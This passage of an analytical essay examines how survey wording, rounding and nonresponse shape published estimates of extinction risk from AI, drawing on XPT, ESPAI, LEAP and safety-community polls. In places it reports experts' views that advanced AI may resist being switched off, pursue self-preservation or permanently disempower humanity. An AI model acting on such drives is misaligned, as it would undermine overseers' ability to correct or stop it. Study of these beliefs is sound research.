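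A small market on Manifold, a platform where people bet with play money, avoids the problem in another way. In *If humanity survives to 2100*, the market's creator promises to poll experts in 2100 on what the right estimate would have been, in 2023, of the risk that smarter-than-human AI would cause extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The bets depend only on what survivors will think, so the impossibility of collecting after extinction doesn't distort them. The market stood at 38%, far above any of the XPT or Metaculus medians for AI extinction. But the survivors will know that humanity made it to 2100, which may lead them to judge the danger as smaller than it was.

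## How question wording and response rates affect the spread

The spread of published estimates depends on more than what people believe, because two people with the same belief can give very different numbers, and people with some views may be less willing than others to take part.

### Percentages and odds

XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The organisers then asked the same sample again in a different format. Respondents read ten probabilities for comparison, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and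 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

The first median fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second, for AI, by a factor of 600,000. The 1 in 30 million belongs to the question about AI and the 5% does not, but some retellings pair them, which would imply a factor of 1.5 million. The new format moved the public's median for AI by about 5.8 units in base-10 log-odds, which is also the distance between the 5th and 95th percentile estimates of AI extinction among XPT participants.

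The organisers changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the odds or the examples mattered more. The odds format probably had some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a chance of 1 in 20. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might write 5% but hesitate to write 1 in 20.

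The examples probably had a larger effect. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, who led the XPT, described a follow-up in which his team removed the lowest probabilities from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest one that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything here". If so, their answers depended on the list. The estimate of 1 in 30 million is therefore as doubtful a measure of the public's belief as 2%.

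Karger also recalled a podcast interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By his paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI, and when the interviewer asked if that meant no chance, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Another optimist might have said one in a million. Some of the spread in surveys may come from people who share a vague sense that the risk is low but give it different numbers.

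Asking for percentages can also hide disagreement. Suppose 100 people all answer 5%. Half of them believe the chance is about 1 in 20, while the other half mean "very unlikely" and would write 1 in a million if asked for odds. Asking for odds would widen the gap between the two halves from zero to 4.7 units of base-10 log-odds, without anyone changing their mind.

Other surveys of the public suggest that low answers are much less stable than high ones. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several 2017 online studies in which Spencer Greenberg asked people how likely humanity was to go extinct within 50 years. The medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a factor of 100,000, but the means and the share of people who answered 50% or more both stayed between 11% and 18%. Spread measured in percentage points depends mostly on that fairly stable minority, while spread measured in log-odds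 depends heavily on the unstable low answers.

Even percentage answers vary from survey to survey. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was around 15%, although the most common was about 1%. XPT's public sample had a median of 2% for the same outcome.

It isn't clear how far this applies to experts. Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that, as far as she knows, the XPT effect has appeared only once. If it were common and lasting, she argues, people would lower their estimates as they thought more about AI and came across other rare events. But ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought about them less. This is only modest evidence, because people can think about AI for years without comparing its risks to those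 of rare events such as lightning strikes.

When Rodriguez interviewed Karger in 2024, he had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. They use probabilities more often than the public does, so the effect on them is presumably smaller. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would be a factor of 600, which would turn 5% into less than 0.01%. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research in which people tended to overestimate rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 1, which is another reason to suspect that some low estimates are too high.

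### Different wordings in the expert surveys

Wording also partly explains why ESPAI's median was 10% for loss of control but 5% for AI advances in general. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the people who answered each version should have held about the same range of beliefs. If those beliefs were coherent, the two medians can't both be accurate.

The wording also affected the spread. In both 2022 and 2023, the interquartile range was ten percentage points wider when the question asked about loss of control, and fourteen months of news about AI did not change the ranges. If two studies ask different questions and their interquartile ranges differ by ten points, their respondents may still disagree equally.

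Wording also affects researchers' forecasts of dates. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They asked others for its probability within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two methods are logically equivalent because they measure points on the same probability curve, but respondents did not treat them as equivalent. Earlier forecasting research had documented the same problem without settling which method is more accurate.

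LEAP's first survey gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked them to predict what share of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not the probability of a scenario. A panellist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and another who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. The spread of these answers therefore can't be read as a spread of probabilities, and the institute has since reworded its report.

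Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario includes a great deal of progress, which might lead panellists to expect more than they otherwise would. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, replied that "best matching" also covers futures slower than the slow scenario. He added that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the results would follow. Those tests would be particularly useful if they measured framing's effect on the spread as well as on the average.

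Respondents may interpret the same question differently. AI Impacts tried to reduce this by having test respondents talk through the questions aloud. Two researchers who expect the same future could still answer 20% and 2% if one counts a comfortable life under permanent machine rule as disempowerment and the other counts only death.

### Answers in round numbers

A small difference in answers doubled ESPAI's median, from 5% on the general question to 10% on loss of control. The share of respondents answering 10% or more was 47% on the first question and 51% on the second, which was enough to move the median from one popular answer to the next. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, differed by only a fifth.

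Rounding can also hide or exaggerate changes of mind. Suppose people round their estimates to the nearest of 0%, 5% or 10%. A person whose estimate rises from 3% to 7% still answers 5%, while one whose estimate rises from 7.4% to 7.6% doubles their answer. Anyone whose estimate is between one in a million and 2.4% answers 0%, which can hide a more than 10,000-fold difference in odds.

In a large group, some of these errors cancel out. Suppose a field's real estimates are spread evenly between 2.5% and 7.5%, and everyone rounds to 5%. If every estimate rises by one point, a fifth of the field crosses 7.5% and starts answering 10%. The mean answer correctly rises by one point, but the median and both quartiles stay at 5%, so a reader who looked only at those would see no change.

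The standard deviation of the answers rises from zero to two points, even though the real estimates are no further apart than before. In a panel survey, it would also seem that four-fifths of the members had not changed their estimates and the rest had changed theirs by five points, when all of them had changed by one. Rounding therefore matters most when changes are small and the real estimates are close together, and much less for the gap between someone at 1% and someone at 50%.

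### Researchers who refuse to answer

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 people to take its survey in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of them, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully.

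The objection about assumptions applies to the five-category question but not to the extinction questions. Even on the five-category question, a respondent can accept the premise for the sake of argument and still give the worst outcome 0%. But Dietterich is right that the form gives him no good way to record his view. Someone who thinks nobody can put a sensible number on the risk has to invent one or quit the survey, and quitting removes that view from the published distribution.

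Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. More specific questions might well improve the answers but wouldn't necessarily lower them, since the loss-of-control question names a mechanism and its answers were higher. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people who get less email and people keen to be heard.

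Grace told the magazine that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In October 2025, she answered criticisms of the method in the FAQ. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, which she calls typical or high for a survey of this kind. In an analysis of 199 surveys that she cites, the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys that invited more than 20,000 people.

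A low response rate matters only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. Of those who replied in 2023, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. With 85% of the invited researchers missing, the true share could in principle be anywhere from about 6% to 91%. Grace's defence therefore depends on her reasons for thinking that the decision to reply had little to do with opinions about risk:

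- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have chosen to take part because of the questions about extinction.
- About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. If the least worried 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%.
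- Among respondents who had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines only "a little" or "very little", the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Someone who can't remember thinking about the subject is unlikely to have joined because of it.

These are good reasons to believe that worried volunteers didn't produce the 5% median. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same typical answer as everyone else, as the third reason suggests, "5%" may partly be a conventional way of writing "unlikely but possible". The XPT's public sample, most of whom were presumably not experts on AI, also gave a median in the low single figures.

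### Why the median is safer than the spread

Losing many people from both ends of the distribution can leave the median unchanged, but it changes any measure of spread. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 researchers, 300 would answer 0%, 400 would answer 5% and 300 would answer 40%. The table shows what a survey would find under three response patterns. In the second, 10% of the people at each extreme reply, compared with 20% of those in the middle. In the third, these rates are reversed.

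| Who replies | Answers at 0%, 5% and 40% | Median | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Interquartile range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300, 400, 300 | 5% | 14% | 17 | 40 |
| Mostly the middle | 30, 80, 30 | 5% | 11% | 15 | 0 |
| Mostly the extremes | 60, 40, 60 | 5% | 16% | 19 | 40 |

The median is 5% in every row. The interquartile range falls to zero in the second row because so many people give identical answers. Real data would change less abruptly. The standard deviation changes by only a few points, but that is more than the change on either extinction question between 2022 and 2023.

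ESPAI may have missed some people with low estimates. Grace reports that around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. In the most extreme case, if all of them had answered 0% on the five-category question, about 51% of answers would have been below 5%, the median would have fallen to just under 5%, and the share of zeros would have risen by about 10 to 15 percentage points. The real effect should be much smaller, because extinction first appears on the third page and many of these people probably left for ordinary reasons. Still, refusals like Dietterich's could greatly increase the share of very low answers while barely moving the median.

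Grace thinks AI safety researchers, who are at the high end, are probably more likely than others to take part, because some wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited, but she considers them too few to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, and not all of those work on safety. Researchers who dislike the focus on such risks, by contrast, may stay away. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and two of the twelve who used it objected to the likely consequences of such research. Their concerns included that the results would be used to argue for slowing AI down and that long-term risks draw attention away from other problems.

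The clearest effect of nonresponse on the spread comes from women, who in 2023 responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. A sample with too few women would overstate the spread, though probably only slightly, because women made up about a tenth of the researchers. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Because there are biases in several directions, it is hard to say whether the true spread is wider or narrower than the measured one.

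AI Impacts could test further for nonresponse bias by offering a random group of researchers much more than the usual $50, an idea Grace raises. If the additional respondents had the same median but a different share of answers at 0% or above 50%, that would show a bias in the spread that her current checks can't detect.

### What researchers say worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London avoided probabilities altogether. They object that surveys like ESPAI "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research". In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take part, without payment, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only about 4.3% of those invited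 gave the answers they analysed.

One of their questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote answers. The team sorted these by hand into about 50 categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Another 4% of replies were about alignment and control, meaning whether people can keep AI acting in line with human values. If no reply was in both categories, the two combined would make up 7.4% and rank fourth. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. Combining categories would also move other worries up the ranking,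 since nearly a quarter of replies mentioned misuse or overuse.

These results are compatible with ESPAI's. A researcher could give AI a 5% chance of ending humanity in the long run but name misinformation as the greater worry because they are almost certain AI will spread it this year. Another might name job losses because they can imagine doing something about them. Respondents can name only one main worry, so their answers don't show how likely they think their second or third worry is. If everyone put the chance of extinction at 10% but worried more about something else, no one would name extinction.

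Still, the contrast may reflect how seriously people take their own estimates. By simple arithmetic, a 10% chance of extinction should outweigh most other concerns, and 38% of ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If many of them would still name misinformation first, they may discount distant events or not fully believe the number they wrote. The two surveys had different samples, so finding out how many people this describes would require asking the same researchers both questions.

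The complaint about masking diversity is fair when a headline gives only the median, but less fair when the full set of answers is reported, because those answers vary widely. An open question captures a different kind of diversity, because researchers who agree on the probability of every outcome could still name different worries, and those who name the same worry could differ a hundredfold on how likely it is. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about beliefs more directly, with a question on whether artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Fifty-one per cent agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

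### An audience that chose to attend

Estimates are much higher when people know the subject in advance and come because of it. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superhuman AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of matching surveys that 89 of the about 180 attendees completed before and after the talk. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was in the 40–60% band and their mean was about 50%. The corresponding ESPAI figures in 2023 were 5% and 16.2%.

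Self-selection is the most obvious reason for the gap, but Kestin and Soares list others. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out some ways of avoiding disaster. Only 9% of the matched group were faculty or academic researchers, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. Attendees also chose from seven bands instead of typing a number. Just one band was below 5%, and the middle band, which people with no firm view often choose, was 40–60%.

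Many respondents did not hold their answers firmly. After a 13-minute talk and about 48 minutes of discussion and questions, 29 moved to a higher band and six to a lower one. The median rose to the 60–80% band. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before moved most, rising 12 points on average. Some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the poll was anonymous.

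The Harvard results also show a weakness in one of Grace's checks for self-selection, which looked only at ESPAI respondents who were new to AI risk. Before the Harvard talk, attendees who knew little about the subject gave estimates about as high as those of attendees who knew a lot, so the same check might have suggested that self-selection wasn't a problem. But the newcomers had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The check is more convincing for ESPAI because its invitation didn't mention risk, so the email's vague wording is probably a stronger protection against self-selection than the check. Surveys of AI safety specialists lack that protection, since many of their respondents chose their careers because they were worried about AI.

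## Expert panels and specialist surveys since 2025

LEAP's organisers avoided part of the self-selection problem by choosing which experts to invite. The 339 who had joined by the first report included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Twenty of those from industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions, and the organisers plan to survey all three groups until 2028.

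Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and explained their forecasts in writing. These explanations can reveal disagreement that isn't visible in the forecasts alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, but for very different reasons. Some thought the rush to build data centres was a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring anyone. Such forecasts could diverge quickly once evidence favours one of the explanations.

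### Uncertainty and disagreement in the first three waves

LEAP panellists give a central forecast for each quantity, along with a 25th and a 75th percentile. For the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median central forecast was 18% and the median 25th percentile was 9%. A typical expert therefore saw a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 9%.

Murphy and colleagues used these percentiles to estimate a full distribution for each expert, then combined the distributions into one. Across all the questions on which panellists could express their uncertainty, 49% of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts.

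That result covers quantities such as electricity use and benchmark scores, from three surveys about AI progress, science and social impact. It doesn't cover the risk of catastrophe. The organisers first asked about that in the ninth wave, and each panellist gives a single probability for it. The even split is also an average over many questions, so experts may mostly disagree on some questions and mostly share the same doubts on others.

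Experts disagreed widely even on fairly concrete questions. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in at least half of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. In 2025 the panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of experts put it above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%.

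Those two quartiles are 51 percentage points apart, and their odds differ by a factor of 10. On ESPAI's open-ended extinction question in 2023, the quartiles were 19 points apart, but their odds probably differed by a factor of about 25. Experts therefore disagree more about mathematics than about extinction when the gap is measured in percentage points, but less when it is measured as a ratio of odds.

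Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. Most of the disagreement must therefore lie within the groups.

### The same people, asked again

In the first wave, panellists compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier inventions. The scale ran from a "technology of the year", such as the video recorder, to a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press. Electricity and the car were examples of a "technology of the century". Each panellist divided 100% among the levels.

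The organisers repeated the question in the eighth wave. Among experts who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade", at 38%, to "technology of the century", at 43%.

Because these experts are the same people, newcomers can't explain the change. It also looks like a small convergence, since more than half of the experts now favour a single level and the most common choice is the same in both groups. But a panellist's favourite level is only part of their answer. Someone who moves from 45% on "decade" and 40% on "century" to the reverse would count as having switched, despite hardly changing their mind. In addition, the question is about the size of AI's impact, and two people who expect it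 to be as large as electricity's can disagree completely about whether it will be safe.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, included its first questions about catastrophe. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, assuming first slow and then rapid progress to 2030. The table shows the experts' medians, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported them.

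| AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 13 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That fits its estimates for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The difference makes sense because the scenarios only describe AI up to 2030. If progress is slow until then, there may be hardly any AI capable of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but it could still be developed in the decades before 2050 or 2100.

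The median expert's overall estimate, without assuming either scenario, should lie between the two columns, which for 2100 means between 2% and 10%. This follows if each panellist thinks moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, and rapid progress at least as dangerous as moderate. Each person's overall estimate is then between their own two answers, so the median of those estimates must be between the two medians.

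XPT used the same 10% threshold. Its AI experts gave a median of 12% by 2100, slightly above the top of this range, and its superforecasters gave 2.13%, close to the bottom. The comparison doesn't show that experts became less worried after 2022, because XPT's experts were specialists willing to debate existential risk for months, while LEAP's include many economists and policy experts whom the organisers picked for their prominence.

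Experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. In the ninth wave, the median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public's median was 35%. In XPT, by contrast, the superforecasters had been much less worried than the experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity. Together, these results suggest that the two groups agree that AI will probably do serious damage but disagree about how bad the damage could get.

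### Speed or danger

If experts disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance, a few years of observing its progress should bring their estimates together, but the estimates could remain far apart if the disagreement is about how dangerous fast-advancing AI would be.

LEAP's medians give a rough idea of how much disagreement about the speed of AI progress could widen the spread of estimates. Suppose every panellist put the risk by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, and they disagreed only about which to expect. The odds given by a panellist certain of rapid progress would be about 5 times those given by one certain of slow progress. But few people are that certain. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a panellist who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would estimate the risk at 2.8%, and one who gave it a 50% chance would estimate it at 6%, a little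 more than twice as high.

Published estimates of AI risk vary much more than that. The upper quartile of answers to ESPAI's open-ended question was probably about 25 times the lower quartile, and the 95th percentile of XPT's estimates of AI extinction was more than 600,000 times the 5th. Those questions are about different outcomes, and different people answered them, but disagreement over progress to 2030 seems far too small to explain gaps this large. XPT's superforecasters also raised their estimate of extinction four- to fivefold when they assumed that transformative AI would arrive by 2070, but that change is small compared with the differences among them.

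The panellists' written reasons also suggest that danger is the larger issue. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of the world's population. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules.

That hope depends partly on how governments respond. Panellists again drew different conclusions from the same event, Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model widely. Those who expected the US, UK or EU to restrict a new model soon took the decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a restriction later argued that governments don't need to act if companies hold back voluntarily. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of such a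 restriction by 2030.

In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The odds differ by a factor of about 200. For severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%, and the odds differ by a factor of only 1.6. The sceptics apparently saw a substantial risk of serious harm from AI, but much later.

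But the outcome also changed. Severe harm included major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction, so some of the agreement may come from the milder outcomes. The organisers had also chosen participants because they disagreed, so the original gap is a poor guide to the field as a whole.

LEAP's scenarios may also understate the importance of speed because a panellist who imagines slow progress to 2030 can still expect extremely powerful AI by 2060. The 2% estimate for the slow scenario includes any danger panellists see in that later AI. Two panellists could therefore agree about progress to 2030 and about how dangerous any particular AI would be, but give different answers in both scenarios because they expect different progress over the following thirty years.

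Medians alone can't show how much of the disagreement is explained by speed, because they don't show how far apart panellists were within each scenario. The closer together the estimates for the rapid scenario are, compared with overall estimates, the more speed explains. The comparison would also require each panellist's probabilities for the scenarios, which can't be obtained from the scenario question in LEAP's first wave.

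Panellists answered that question by predicting one another's choices, not by estimating how likely each scenario was. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The institute presented these figures as probabilities until it corrected the wording in December 2025.

### What counts as a catastrophe caused by AI

Panellists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid-progress scenario, the experts' median estimate by 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute divided each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. By this measure, the median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

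Experts seem to expect the other risks to be roughly the same in both scenarios. In the rapid scenario, the total risk is 15% and the risk from AI is 10%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. In the slow scenario, the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7% and the other risks again come to about 5%. This calculation is rough because it combines medians that may be different people's answers, but it gives no sign that the typical expert thinks rapid progress would make the world much safer from nuclear war or natural pandemics.

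Some of the disagreement over AI's share was about attribution. Panellists who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the familiar dangers as separate from AI. Two panellists might both expect a war in which AI systems help choose targets, and think it equally likely to kill a billion people, but give different estimates for AI because only one counts the war as an AI catastrophe.

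### Where predictions diverge

In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers about AI that automates AI research. They came from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI development, and would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers of AI.

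After that point, the researchers' predictions diverged. They agreed that AI could eventually improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when this would happen and how to govern it. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The point of divergence matters because many arguments for catastrophe depend on what happens after it. Researchers could keep agreeing about each year's advances in coding and mathematics while their estimates of extinction risk stayed just as far apart. The 80% who saw a severe risk are weaker evidence of wider opinion. The team recruited people at leading AI companies and people who had published on self-improving AI, and someone who thinks the idea is fanciful is unlikely to have published on it.

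### Familiarity with safety research

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, conducted to look for the beliefs behind high and low estimates. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and reported how well they knew various technical concepts. Field did not collect probabilities.

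| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

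Safety researchers differ most from the other two groups on whether the risks are overstated. The gap is also large on whether people could turn off a dangerous system, but much smaller on whether such a system would try to preserve itself. If this pattern holds more widely, the dispute is more about whether people could stop advanced AI than about what it would try to do.

But very few safety researchers took part. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a Cambridge fellowship programme to which Field also belonged. The figures for academics are more reliable because academics made up about two-thirds of the sample.

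Field concludes that experts fall into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is that experts who think the risks are overstated also tend to think that AIs will have no goals of their own and will be easy to turn off. Correlations like these would also appear if experts were spread evenly from unworried to very worried.

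The standard deviations for the statements range from 1.03 to 1.32. An even spread over all five options would produce 1.41, and a half-and-half split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would produce 2, so respondents were not evenly divided between the two extremes. They could still have formed two milder groups, one at "agree" and one at "disagree". At least 20% must have held views from both sides, since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought these risks were overstated.

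The least concerned respondents tended to know least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

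Field suggests that teaching these concepts could change minds, and it could for someone who has never considered why a machine might resist being turned off. But people who are already worried are more likely to learn the concepts, while people who think the subject is confused have little reason to. In the 2023 ESPAI, people who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher estimates of extinction risk. If familiarity mattered as much as Field's clusters suggest, the difference would probably have been larger.

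### Specialists in AI safety

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates than other AI researchers, but they disagree with one another. Two polls in 2021 and one in February 2026 covered overlapping communities.

| Poll | Answers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2021 poll | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
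| Second 2021 poll | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including through misuse | 10% | 23% |
| February 2026 poll | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

Many of the same organisations took part in both 2021 polls, but the second poll's median was a third of the first's. The second poll covered deliberate misuse as well as accidents, which should if anything have made its median higher.

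A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism, ran the first poll. Five of the 27 people who named their employer worked there, and their median estimate was 70%. In the second poll, only one of 43 people worked there. The first poll's median was still 26% without the MIRI staff and the people who named no employer, so MIRI's share of the respondents explains little of the difference between the polls.

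The answer format may explain more of the difference. Respondents in the first poll typed a number, while those in the second chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. They could reasonably infer from that list that most people were expected to give low answers. The pollsters may also have attracted different people, since anyone following the first researcher's online discussions knew he thought the risk was high.

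The 2026 respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on threats to humanity's survival. Their median of 25% is between the two medians from 2021, so the three polls are not good evidence that safety specialists have become more or less worried. The question also covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war and pandemics, so it is a poor measure of AI risk alone.

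Answers in the 2026 group ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people, or 15%, answered 70% or more. The interquartile range of 36 percentage points is almost twice that of ESPAI's open-ended question in 2023. But the odds at the upper quartile are only 6 times those at the lower quartile, compared with probably 25 times for ESPAI. Safety specialists disagree more than other researchers about the risk in percentage points, but less about its order of magnitude.

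Respondents at the summit were also less sure what will happen than ESPAI's. Their estimates had a mean of 34.1% and a standard deviation of 24.2 points, so disagreement makes up about 26% of the total variance, compared with 39% for ESPAI's open-ended question. Their average individual uncertainty was 0.17, twice ESPAI's 0.08. Many ESPAI respondents gave estimates near zero, meaning they were almost certain that humanity will avoid disaster, while few people at the summit were that confident of either outcome.

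Estimates varied partly because respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, "which may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another would not call a future disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

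In this poll, expectations about when artificial general intelligence will arrive explained little of the variation in risk estimates. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of such AI, and those with earlier dates tended to give higher risks. But the correlation was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates, and with 59 respondents even this could be chance. Half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and dates would probably explain more in a group whose expectations were more spread out.

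A critic objected online that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a certain outlook and had circulated influential memos beforehand. One of the organisers accepted that the invitations were selective but thought many people had answered before reading the memos. Selective invitations and shared memos would both tend to make the answers more alike, so the spread of estimates among people who study these risks is probably wider than the poll suggests.

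People who aren't leaders in the field also give high estimates. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey whose participants had forecast AI progress in 2025, and described them as roughly equivalent to junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes from HLMI a chance above 10%, whereas 38% of ESPAI's respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%. Half of the participants also expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, which is a reason to take their short-term expectations seriously. That accuracy is much weaker evidence for their estimates of catastrophe, because someone can predict test scores well without knowing whether a high-scoring system would be safe.

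### A majority for slowing down

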